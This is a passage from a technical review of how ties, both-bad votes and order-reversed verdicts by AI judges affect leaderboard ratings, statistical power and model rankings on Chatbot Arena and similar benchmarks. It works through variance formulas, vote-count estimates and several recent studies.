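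| TrueSkill | 0.0% | +0.5% |

The improvement from leaving ties out was statistically significant in 18 of 23 comparisons, but it was small. On the search votes, for example, Bradley-Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Elo gained most on the image votes, from 42.8% to 45.1%, but was still less accurate than the other three systems were with ties included.

The paper also reports accuracy on decisive votes alone, where the system must predict a winner. This accuracy depends only on which model has the higher rating, so it is the part of the test closest to a ranking. The median gain was 0.7%.

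Part of the gain may come from how online systems update. Elo ratings keep fluctuating because every vote moves them, so the weaker of two similar models is sometimes ahead by chance. Suppose 35% of votes are ties, whichever models are competing. Counting the ties as half-wins shrinks the average gap between two similar models by about 35% but shrinks the random movement by only about 19%, so the weaker model is ahead more often. Skipping the ties fixes this, but so would keeping them and lowering K, the constant that limits each update, by 35%. The control, which skips random votes, can't rule this out, because once average ratings have levelled off, it changes neither the average gap nor the size of the random movement.

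The result may not apply to a leaderboard that fits all its votes at once, since it has no such movement. Better prediction also does not necessarily mean a more accurate ranking, because a system can predict votes well by reproducing any biases the voters have.

Tang and colleagues do not report whether skipping ties changed the order of the models, but other work on Arena votes suggests that skipping them has little effect on the order. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that ratings computed without ties had a correlation of 0.999 with their main ratings.

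### Easy prompts and prompts with one right answer

For the second experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from the text dataset on difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity, the most objective ones. The most subjective prompts produced fewer ties, and the ratios for the other groups were not clearly different from 1.

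Besides easy prompts, Tang and colleagues point to objective questions as a source of ties, since two correct answers will be the same. They say that creative tasks may provoke stronger preferences, and so fewer ties.

These ratios show that the prompt affects how often votes end in a tie, but they are too small to establish that it explains most ties. If other prompts end in a tie 35% of the time, the easiest ones do so about 48% of the time. If one prompt in ten is in the easiest group, the group's ties above the 35% rate make up only about 4% of all ties.

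A single AI model assigned the labels, and the paper reports no human check of them. Random labelling errors would put some easy prompts in the wrong group and make the groups look more alike, so the true effect could be larger. The two ratios also overlap to an unknown extent, because some questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", are both easy and objective, and the paper analyses each rating separately.

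Closeness in rating seemed to matter even less. The researchers sorted all 106,000 text votes by the gap between the two models' ratings. The risk of a tie was about the same across gaps, except in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, where the ratio fell to between 0.89 and 0.96.

They take this as further evidence that ties do not indicate equal ability, but the standard tie models also predict a weak relationship between rating gap and tie rate at moderate gaps. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, Rao and Kupper's model predicts a tie rate of 33% at a gap of 100 Elo points and 26% at 200, while Davidson's predicts 34% and 32%. The paper groups gaps by percentile rather than points, so it is hard to tell whether the observed pattern is flatter than these predictions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are clearly more common between closely matched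 Arena models.

### Similar answers and stricter judges

Ties also depend on which two models are competing. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1.8 million Arena votes by how the two models were related. Different versions of one model tied in 44% of votes and models of different sizes from one generation in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Related models usually have similar scores, but the difference mostly remained among pairs whose scores were equally close.

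Pairs of models that worded their answers more similarly also tied more often, with a correlation of about 0.4. Objective prompts may produce ties for the same reason, since two correct answers to them can't differ much. The correlation also gives some support to the earlier suggestion that model A tied so often because its answers resembled the baseline's.

The 35% figure includes both-bad votes. Chen and colleagues counted ties and both-bad votes separately in the same vote log, from May 2023 to August 2024, and found rates of 18.7% and 17.0%. Their sum, 35.7%, explains most of the disagreement between published tie rates of about a fifth and over a third. The 30–40% tie rate in Tang and colleagues' datasets therefore probably includes both-bad votes too. If so, the 1.37 ratio may understate how much easy prompts raise the rate of ordinary ties, because two models seldom both fail on an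 easy prompt.

Both-bad votes have a different cause from ordinary ties. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change during the study period, such as dated releases and models with published weights. For the same pair, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed flat.

Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise. It was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for language, code, maths and seven markers of difficulty, and 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It also appeared over time among votes from the same internet address. Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to satisfy as AI models improved.

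If an analyst counts both-bad votes as ties, the combined tie rate of an unchanged pair of models will therefore rise from month to month. Two equally good models can have different tie rates just because users voted on one of them later.

### How the mix of prompts can reverse an order

If the prompt affects the chance of a tie, a model's score under the half-win rule depends partly on which prompts it happened to receive. Suppose judges compare models G and H with the same baseline on easy and hard prompts, with these results:

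| Prompts | Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | G | 22% | 8% | 70% | 57% |
| Easy | H | 20% | 10% | 70% | 55% |
| Hard | G | 62% | 28% | 10% | 67% |
| Hard | H | 60% | 30% | 10% | 65% |

G is slightly better on both kinds of prompt. Suppose G receives 800 easy prompts and 200 hard ones, while H receives 200 easy and 800 hard. In total, G has 300 wins, 120 losses and 580 ties, and H has 520 wins, 260 losses and 220 ties. Under the half-win rule, G scores 59% and H scores 63%, so the weaker model ranks first.

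The half-win rule penalises G because ties pull a score towards 50%, and G's score is above that. For two models that trail the baseline, the rule would instead favour the one with more easy prompts.

Dropping the ties gives G 71.4% and H 66.7%, which ranks them correctly because the decisive judgments split in fairly similar proportions on easy and hard prompts. Suppose instead that judges who pick a winner on an easy prompt are nearly guessing, so G wins 16% of easy prompts and loses 14%, while H wins 15% and loses 15%. G is still better on both kinds of prompt, but without ties it scores 60.0% and H scores 65.4%. Dropping ties removes the tied easy prompts but keeps the near-guesses on the other easy prompts.

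A more reliable correction is to give both models the same mix of hard and easy prompts. To get an even split, the analyst would count each of G's hard prompts 2.5 times and each of its easy prompts 0.625 times, and do the reverse for H. With the original table, G then scores 62% and H 60% under the half-win rule.

Differences this large are unlikely between models that are on Chatbot Arena at the same time, because visitors do not choose which models answer. They are more plausible between models from different periods, because visitors' prompts change over time. Bakshi and colleagues reweighted the votes on related models to match the prompt mix of unrelated ones, which hardly changed their estimates of how lopsided the votes between related models are. This result is somewhat reassuring, but they could adjust only for the prompt features that the dataset records.

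### Putting the prompt into the rating model

Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems take the prompt into account. Subtracting the same difficulty term from both models' scores does not affect a pairwise judgment, because the difference between the scores stays the same. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, therefore include prompt difficulty only in the part of their model that handles scores for single answers. To affect a pairwise judgment, the prompt has to change the gap between the models or the chance of a tie.

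Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, change the gap. Each prompt has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and a model with ability θ succeeds on it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance that one model's answer beats another's then depends on the difference between their values of p, multiplied by a constant that starts at 4. For example, if two models have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 and a prompt has a sharpness of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the models succeed 62% and 38% of the time, and the stronger one should win 73% of comparisons. At a difficulty of −5 both almost always succeed, and at 5 both almost always fail. In either case, the stronger model should win only 51% of comparisons, so a close result on a very easy or very hard prompt is hardly any evidence that the models are equally able.

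Li and colleagues fitted this model to 18 recent language models, all of which answered every prompt. They combined benchmark questions that have correct answers with Arena prompts, for which an AI model trained on human votes scored the answers. They treated a small difference in scores as a tie and dropped it, and counted two low scores as evidence that both models had failed. On coding prompts, keeping the ties barely changed the accuracy of predicted winners, from 77.8% to 77.7%. Removing the both-bad evidence lowered accuracy to 77.1%, but the fitted model's score for identifying pairs in which both answers were poor fell from 0.90 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

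*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that adjusts both the gap between models' scores and the chance of a tie for each prompt. It uses a language model trained on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to produce a separate leaderboard for each prompt. One version uses Rao and Kupper's formulas and also estimates the tie parameter, θ, for each prompt. Raising θ from 2 to 20 raises the tie rate between equally strong models from a third to 90%. For two models whose scores differ by 1, the same increase makes a tie pull the scores together only about a quarter as strongly. The fit can thus attribute a tie on an easy prompt mostly to the prompt.

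Another version handles both-bad votes by adding an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1. If the two real models have strengths r₁ and r₂, then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₂)

Two models with strengths of 1 would receive a both-bad vote a third of the time. If both strengths rise to 4, the share falls to a ninth, although the models are still equally strong. This solves the problem of models C and D, whose identical scores did not show that all 40 of D's undecided prompts were failures.

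Frick and colleagues tested their system on 41,507 votes that were not in its training data. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin toss, and the best prompt-specific version improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. This is stronger evidence that prompts affect the outcome of a vote than the risk ratios are, although it does not isolate their effect on ties. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also lets each model's strength vary with features of the prompt, such as its length and topic, but it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which does not model ties.

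Prompt-specific predictions can also correct for differences in the mix of prompts each model received. Frick and colleagues choose a set of prompts, predict how every pair of models would fare on each, and fit one leaderboard to the predictions, so that all the models are ranked on the same prompts. In the two categories tested, Chinese and maths, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a leaderboard close to one computed from actual votes.

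*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's score as an average over a fixed population of prompts and allows a tie as a third verdict. The method estimates how likely each pair of models was to be compared on a given prompt and uses this to correct the average, much as the weights of 2.5 and 0.625 do for G. It requires every pair to have had some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt. If Arena retired a model before visitors began asking for a certain kind of task, the votes cannot show how that model would have done on it.

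## How tie handling changes the number of votes needed

The tie rule also affects how certain a result appears. Dropping ties leaves fewer votes but a larger lead, while the half-win rule keeps every vote but shrinks the lead. In a comparison of two models, these effects almost cancel if the analyst calculates the uncertainty of the half-win score correctly.

### The variance of a half-win score

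Score each vote as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With w and t again standing for the shares of wins and ties, the average score is s = w + t/2. The variance of one vote is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average. A tie's squared score is 0.25, so the average squared score is w + t/4, which equals s − t/4. Therefore

variance = s(1 − s) − t/4

The first part, s(1 − s), is the variance of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability s. Ties reduce the variance because a score of 0.5 is usually close to the average, while a win or a loss is far from it. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025), a paper on rating models, also notes that a win and a loss indicate more variable results than two draws, but argues that both pairs should affect estimated strengths in exactly the same way.

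Model A had 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties against the baseline. The variance per vote is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, so the standard error over 100 votes is √(0.14/100), or 3.7 percentage points. The table compares this with three other calculations. Its last column divides the lead over 50% by the standard error, and values above about 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level.

| Calculation | Win rate | Standard error | Lead divided by error |
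|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins, correct variance | 60% | 3.7 points | 2.7 |
| Half-wins, treated as coin flips | 60% | 4.9 points | 2.0 |
| Half-wins, every vote entered twice | 60% | 3.5 points | 2.9 |
| Ties dropped | 66.7% | 6.1 points | 2.7 |

Treating half-wins as coin flips makes A's lead look barely significant. The third row shows what can happen with the implementation that Huang and colleagues described, which makes two entries for every vote. The win rate is correct, but software that treats the 200 entries as independent votes will usually report too small an error. With no ties, the error would be too small by a factor of 1.4.

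Dropping ties gives almost the same ratio as the correct half-win calculation, so it adds no real evidence that A is better. The match is exact if the test uses the variance that would apply if wins and losses were equally likely. That variance is (1 − t)/4, and both rules then reduce to

(W − L) / √(W + L)

where W and L are the numbers of wins and losses. For A this is 20/√60, or 2.6.

Ties limit how large the difference between two models can be, but they don't rule one out. A test that ignores ties gives the same result for a model with 30 wins, 10 losses and no ties as for one with 30 wins, 10 losses and 960 ties. Both records are good evidence that the model wins more often than it loses, but the second model's advantage rarely shows, so its half-win rate is only 51%, compared with 75% for the first.

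In *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, Krauth (1973) studied a version of the sign test that keeps ties and concluded that in large samples no other test would detect a real difference more often. In *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, Irle and Klosener (1980) corrected that result and showed that no single best sign test exists for certain broad hypotheses.

When ties count as half-wins, the standard errors that software produces automatically can be wrong. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a ranking of AI agents, calls the half-win rule the standard approximation because it lets the analyst keep the formula for wins and losses. The fitted scores are fine, but the formula's usual standard errors treat each tie as a coin flip and so understate the evidence. *CoArena* avoids the opposite mistake, overstating the evidence, by entering a single consensus judgment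 when several people judge the same comparison.

LMSYS avoided the coin-flip problem on Chatbot Arena by using "sandwich" standard errors, which measure how far the actual votes fall from the fitted probabilities. LMSYS chose them over a resampling method because they gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples. They remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, and they give the correct variance when ties are counted as half-wins. The standard error of A's 70-point Elo lead is about 27 points with this method and 35 with the ordinary one.

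### Vote counts for Arena comparisons

Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, published in January 2026, estimates how many votes it takes to detect a preference between two models. If δ is the winner's margin over 50% among decisive votes, the number of decisive votes needed is about

2.63 / δ²

A 56–44 split needs about 731 votes for a 90% chance of a result significant at the 5% level. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

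Lee examined 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six pairs had a margin of 10 percentage points or less, and a comparison at the median margin of those six would require 506 votes. Lee also found that concentrating votes on the most informative kinds of prompt would not help on Arena, because the evidence is spread thinly over many kinds.

The main analysis drops ties, which Lee describes as a best case because every remaining vote favours one side. In an appendix, Lee tests other rules and reports a median tie rate of 11.4% among well-sampled Arena pairs, rising to 21.1% among pairs with margins of 10 points or less. Lee then recalculates the 10th-percentile margin, which nine in ten pairs exceed.

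| A tie counts as | 10th-percentile margin | Votes needed, according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a win for each model | 0.105 | 300 |
| A loss for the first-listed model | 0.093 | 385 |

Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect, but the rise from 186 to 300 votes does not support that conclusion. The first figure counts only decisive votes, while the second counts all votes and uses the wrong variance. The half-win margin is 79% of the margin without ties, which implies a tie rate of 21%. At that rate, collecting 186 decisive votes takes about 235 votes in all. The other 65 come from calculating the variance as if each half-win were a coin flip. With the correct variance, counting ties as half-wins also takes about 235 votes, the same number an analyst would need to collect if dropping the ties.

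This breakdown follows from the variance formula and does not appear in Lee's paper. Under the formula, dropping ties multiplies the total number of votes needed by 1/(1 − t), and the coin-flip error multiplies it by the same factor again. The breakdown is approximate because the pair at the 10th percentile may differ between rules.

The third row is not a true worst case either, because the first-listed model may be the weaker one. For a pair with a margin of 0.133 and a tie rate of 21%, counting ties against the first-listed model lowers the stronger model's win rate to 50% if it is listed first, and no number of votes would show that it leads. If the weaker model is listed first, the stronger one's margin grows to 0.21 and about 60 votes are enough. The figure of 385 comes from a mixture of such cases.

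The appendix's vote counts are also about a quarter higher than the roughly 150, 240 and 300 that Lee's formula gives for those margins. They are closer to the numbers needed for a 95% chance of detection, although the appendix specifies 90%. This discrepancy does not affect the ratios between the rows.

The main results give the 10th-percentile margin on Arena as 0.082 rather than 0.133, although both figures drop ties and require at least 200 decisive votes per pair. The paper does not explain the difference. With 34 pairs, this percentile depends on the three or four closest pairs, and Lee's 95% interval for it runs from 0.057 to 0.186. By the same formula, a margin of 0.082 requires about 390 votes and one of 0.133 about 150, so the choice between these estimates changes the number of votes needed more than the tie rule does.

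Ties do increase the total number of votes a study must collect. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients do equally well on two treatments, and Nietert and Dooley (2011), in *The power of the sign test given uncertainty*, advise considering the probability of a tie when choosing a sample size. In the 56–44 example, getting 731 decisive votes would take 825 votes in all at Lee's median tie rate of 11.4%. If the tie rate were instead 35.7%, the combined share of ties and both-bad votes that Chen and colleagues found, those 825 votes would include only about 530 decisive ones, and the chance of detecting the difference would fall from 90% to about 79%.

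### Do closely matched models tie more often?

Closely matched models need the most decisive (non-tied) votes to tell apart, and they may also tie more often, which would leave fewer decisive votes per hundred cast. Across well-sampled pairs, Lee found a correlation of −0.575 between margin and tie rate, so closer pairs tended to tie more. Tang and colleagues sorted individual votes by rating gap and found almost no relationship, except that ties were slightly rarer at the widest gaps.

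The two studies use different units. Each of Lee's data points averages hundreds of votes on one pair, which removes much of the chance variation, so even a weak effect on individual votes can produce a strong correlation. But averaging alone cannot explain why Lee's effect is also larger. Lee's close pairs tied nearly twice as often as the median pair, a much bigger difference than any Tang and colleagues found.

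The range of gaps in model strength is a better explanation. LMSYS paired models of similar strength more often than unequal ones, so a sample of individual votes contains many small gaps. Sorting that sample by percentile may leave most of the clearly unequal pairs in the last group, the only one where Tang and colleagues saw a difference. Lee's sample gives each pair equal weight and includes many unequal pairs. Its median margin of 0.321 means that the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 265 Elo points.

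If equally strong language models tie 21.1% of the time, the standard tie models predict that a pair with an 82–18 split of decisive votes will tie less often, about 17% of the time under Davidson's model and 15% under Rao and Kupper's. The difference in strength could therefore account for roughly half of the drop from 21.1% to Lee's median of 11.4%.

The definition of a tie probably contributes too. Tang and colleagues' ties probably include both-bad votes, while Lee's median is lower even than the 18.7% of ordinary ties that Chen and colleagues counted. In Chen and colleagues' account, visitors reject both answers when even the better one falls below an acceptable standard, which depends more on the quality of that answer than on the gap between the two. Suppose ordinary ties make up 20% of votes on close pairs and 10% on distant pairs, and visitors reject both answers in another 17% of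 votes on each. Counting both types of vote as ties gives rates of 37% and 27%, so the ratio between close and distant pairs falls from 2 to 1.37. This weakens the relationship between closeness and ties but would not hide it.

Similarity between models could also make closeness look more important than it is. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a version of Davidson's model that allowed for extra ties between related models. The tie parameter was 1.40 times as high for two versions of one model as for unrelated models, and 1.34 times as high for different sizes from one generation. If several of Lee's close pairs were related, their ties may partly reflect similar answers. Relatedness would affect a large sample of individual votes much less, since about 89% of the votes Bakshi and colleagues studied were between unrelated models.

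The mix of prompts could also cause both a high tie rate and a small margin. A pair of models that happened to receive many easy prompts would have more ties, and its decisive votes might also split more evenly if visitors were nearly guessing.

Close models probably tie more often, but by less than Lee's figures suggest. If the correlation comes from the same 34 pairs as the main results, its 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to −0.29, and the 21.1% tie rate may come from as few as six pairs. Even a correlation of −0.575 means margins account for only a third of the variation in tie rates between pairs, which is consistent with the poor fit Ameli and colleagues found when they used one tie parameter for every pair. A better test would sort votes by rating gap in points instead of percentiles and count ordinary ties separately from both-bad votes.

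The tie rate has only a modest effect on the number of votes a study needs. A tie rate of 21.1% instead of 11.4% raises the total by about 12%, while halving the margin raises it by 300%.

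## Ties created when an AI judge reverses its verdict

Arena visitors declare a tie by pressing a button, but many ties in rankings by AI judges come from reversed verdicts. If a judge prefers model A's answer, then model B's when the same answers are shown in the opposite order, the analyst records a tie to remove position bias. Zheng and colleagues used this rule on MT-Bench, counting a win only when the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and several later studies follow it.

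### How often the order changes the verdict

Zheng and colleagues also measured position bias in a deliberately hard test. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, which produced pairs of nearly identical answers. They then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75.0%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% and GPT-4 in 65.0%. These 2023 rates are out of date, and they came from answers that even people would sometimes struggle to tell apart.

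Part of Claude-v1's bias was toward the label "Assistant A" rather than the position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software-development benchmark. On MT-Bench, where the judges had to pick a winner, consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench, which allowed ties, Claude 3 Haiku's consistency fell to 23%, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 89%. A judge's consistency on one task therefore does not reliably predict its consistency on another. The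 direction of the bias could also change, as it did for GPT-4, which leaned very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench.

The researchers checked whether these reversals were due to chance by giving each judge some of the prompts three times, unchanged. The strongest judges gave their most common verdict for each prompt about 95% of the time or more, so chance could not explain most of their reversals.

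Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better. Part of this relationship comes from how the study estimated the quality gap, which was from the judge's own win rates, with order-inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. If a judge is consistent on 60% of prompts, each of the other 40% counts as half a win, so the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%. Low consistency therefore makes any two models look close in quality, even if they are not.

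### What the both-orders rule does to a win rate

A simple alternative to the rule is to score each order separately and average the scores. The table compares the two methods for one prompt, with a win worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.

| Verdicts on model A in the two orders | Average of the two | Both-orders rule with half-wins |
|---|---|---|
| Win and win | 1 | 1 |
| Win and tie | 0.75 | 0.5 |
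| Win and loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie and tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie and loss | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Loss and loss | 0 | 0 |

If the judge must pick a winner, only the rows without a tie can occur, and the methods agree on all of them. Calling a reversal a tie and counting it as half a win is the same as averaging the two orders.

A tie option separates the methods, because the both-orders rule discards the judge's preference whenever one order produces a winner and the other a tie. Let x be the share of prompts with a win and a tie, and y the share with a tie and a loss. The average then exceeds the both-orders score by

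(x − y)/4

If x is 20% and y is 8%, the both-orders rule lowers model A's win rate by 3 percentage points. The stronger model usually has the larger x, so the rule usually moves its win rate towards 50%.

In *LaoBench*, a benchmark for the Lao language, Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) had two AI judges compare each model's answers to 500 open-ended prompts with those of GPT-5-High, in both orders. They averaged the verdicts from the two orders, counting a tie as half a win. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore score 0.75, while MT-Bench's rule would record a tie.

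The consistency of the judge also affects the win rate. Suppose a judge is consistent on a share c of prompts and prefers model A on a share q of those. On the rest it picks whichever answer comes first. Under the half-win rule, A's win rate is

cq + (1 − c)/2 = 1/2 + c(q − 1/2)

When ties count as half a win, A's margin over 50% is proportional to c, the share of prompts on which the judge is consistent. If A wins 80% of the consistent verdicts (q = 80%), a judge that is consistent on 90% of prompts gives A a win rate of 77%. With GPT-4's consistency of 65.0%, the win rate is 69.5%, and with Claude-v1's 23.8% it is 57%. Dropping the ties gives 80% in all three cases, which hides that Claude-v1 reached a usable verdict on fewer than one prompt in four.

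If c varies from model to model, the half-win rule and dropping ties can rank two models differently, as they did with models A and B. For example, the judge might reverse its verdict more often on a model whose answers resemble the baseline's.

Dropping these ties can also exaggerate a lead. Suppose a judge has no position bias and each of its verdicts independently has a 70% chance of favoring the stronger model. It picks the stronger model in both orders 49% of the time and the weaker one in both orders 9% of the time, and the remaining 42% become ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the correct 70%. Dropping the ties gives 49/58, or 84%, because it keeps only the prompts on which two noisy verdicts matched. This squares the odds of winning, which doubles the lead from 147 Elo points to 294. Real verdicts on the same two answers are far from independent, so the inflation will usually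 be smaller.

Zheng and colleagues mentioned another remedy, judging each pair once in a random order, which halves the number of judgments. The expected win rate equals the average over both orders, but the result is noisier. With 100 prompts, a judge that always picks the first answer would give a win rate of exactly 50% if it saw both orders. If it saw one order at random for each prompt, the expected win rate would still be 50%, but with a standard error of 5 points. The analyst also can't count reversals when each pair is judged in only one order.

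### Position, wording and chance

A verdict can change because of the order of the answers, the wording of the judge's instructions or randomness in the judge's output. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. For each pair of answers, they collected four verdicts, using two wordings of the instructions and both answer orders under each wording. They then looked at the pairs whose verdicts split two against two.

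In a position tie, the judge picks the answer in the same position under both wordings, so its choice reverses when the answers swap places. In a wording tie, the judge prefers one answer under one wording and the opposite answer under the second wording, whatever their order. In a mixed tie, the judge picks whichever answer comes first under one wording and whichever comes second under the other. The table shows how many ties of each type occurred in 3,200 four-verdict votes per row. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 the output is close to deterministic.

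| Judge | Temperature | All 2–2 ties | Position | Wording | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 601 | 386 | 100 | 115 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 929 | 909 | 1 | 19 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1 | 240 | 232 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0 | 250 | 245 | 2 | 3 |

If order had no effect, position ties and mixed ties would be equally common on average. Both would require a chance reversal under each wording, and two chance reversals would go in the same direction half the time. Instead, Qwen at temperature 0 had 909 position ties and 19 mixed ties. In 905 of the 909 position ties, it picked the first answer every time.

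Lowering the temperature made Qwen's verdicts more repeatable but also produced more ties. This is likely because a judge with a slight bias toward whichever answer comes first picks that answer only somewhat more often at temperature 1, but almost every time at temperature 0. Swapping the answers then usually reverses its verdict, which counts as a tie.

The rule for ties then determined whether the lower temperature appeared to help. Each answer pair had a known better answer, and in the main set of 320 votes Qwen's tie rate rose from 19% to 39%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when ties earned no credit, but rose by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled each tie, which earns half credit on average. These changes differ by 9.84 points, half the increase in the tie rate. Neither change was statistically clear on its own in this small set, but a later pooled analysis of 240 items found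 a gain of 2.9 points with the coin toss.

Feng and colleagues also changed Qwen's position preference directly by adding to its instructions a false statement that the second candidate was usually better. On 120 pairs at temperature 1, ties in which Qwen always chose whichever answer came first fell from 11.0% of votes to 4.2%, and ties in which it always chose whichever came second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The answers had not changed, so these ties depended on Qwen's position preference. A similar test on Gemma, with a sentence favouring the first candidate, gave a weaker result that did not meet the study's preset criterion. The first answer was always labelled "A", so the experiment cannot separate a preference for the position from one for the letter.

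Position ties still provide some evidence about the models. On pairs where Qwen only slightly favoured one answer at temperature 1, lowering the temperature raised the tie rate by an average of 37 percentage points. Where it clearly favoured the correct answer, the increase was under one point. Position seems to decide the verdict mainly when the judge has little preference between the answers, which is the best argument for recording a reversal as a tie.

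Chance can change a verdict even when the order of the responses stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0 and counted any change of verdict, including one from a win to a tie. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on 0.13% of verdicts and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least stable, changing 5–10% of its verdicts depending on the benchmark. The changes were concentrated in a minority of items. On items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

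These changes mostly averaged out in Gemini's rankings of ten models. Its top three and top five never changed across the ten runs, although neighbouring models in the middle sometimes swapped places. For the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed between roughly half of all pairs of runs.

The both-orders rule would also record chance reversals as ties. If a judge has no position bias but changes 5% of its verdicts on an identical rerun, it would also change about 5% of them when the answers are swapped. To measure how many ties come from position bias, an analyst therefore also has to rerun the judge with the answers in the same order.

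Ayyagari swapped the order of the answers in a pilot on 80 prompts. Reruns varied by a similar amount in both orders, and the same model won overall. However, the pilot compared a model with a clearly weaker model from the same family, and Ayyagari did not report how many individual verdicts reversed with the order. In the main runs, the baseline's answer always came first, so position bias would shift every model's score in the same direction instead of creating ties.

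*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found more variation at temperature 1. Two small OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so this figure may reflect position bias as well as chance. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time.

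### Five judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026), Han and Kim applied the both-orders rule to comparisons that already had a human vote. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, covering nine models and 33 model pairs, and had five AI judges compare the answers in both orders. They ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry fit, counting each tie as half a win for each model. Rank correlation in the table is Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the ranking from human votes.

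| Judge | Ties after combining orders | Verdict changed with order | Kappa with human votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6% | 10.6% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3% | 12.4% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9% | 14.2% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% | 17.0% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1% | 21.5% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Every judge declared a tie in both orders in 1% or less of comparisons (the first column of percentages minus the second). More than nine in ten of the recorded ties therefore came from verdicts that changed with the order, including cases where the judge picked a winner once and declared a tie once. Chance is very unlikely to explain this for Flash-Lite, because when Han and Kim repeated about 500 of the comparisons, its combined verdict for each one was the same all three times.

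The sample had no human ties. Han and Kim kept only votes that named a winner, a step that removed 27% of the remaining comparisons. The judges could still tie, and each of their ties automatically counted as a disagreement with the voter. If wins are evenly split between the two positions and a judge's tie rate is t, this multiplies its kappa on decisive judgments by

(1 − t)/(1 + t)

If a judge with Luna's tie rate agreed with the voter every time it picked a winner, its kappa would still be only 0.64. Dividing each judge's published kappa by the maximum possible at its tie rate raises the median from 0.22 to about 0.28 and the highest from 0.30 to about 0.41. Ties lowered the agreement, but the judges also often disagreed with the voter when they picked a winner. By the same calculation, their picks matched the human vote 54% to 70% of the time.

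Before collecting the main verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median rank correlation would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a correlation of 0.89 means that a judge reversed the order of two pairs, 0.67 means six, and Luna's 0.17 means fifteen.

Ties alone do not explain these differences. Opus had the fewest ties and Haiku had about 50% more, yet Haiku's ranking was closer to the human one. The judges' preferences seem to matter more. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored the three Anthropic models 0.245 higher than voters did, and voters had ranked those models last. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have affected its verdicts. Han and Kim did not refit the rankings without ties, so the effect of the tie rule alone is unknown. With only nine models, randomly placed disagreements at the same rates could also have produced similar correlations.

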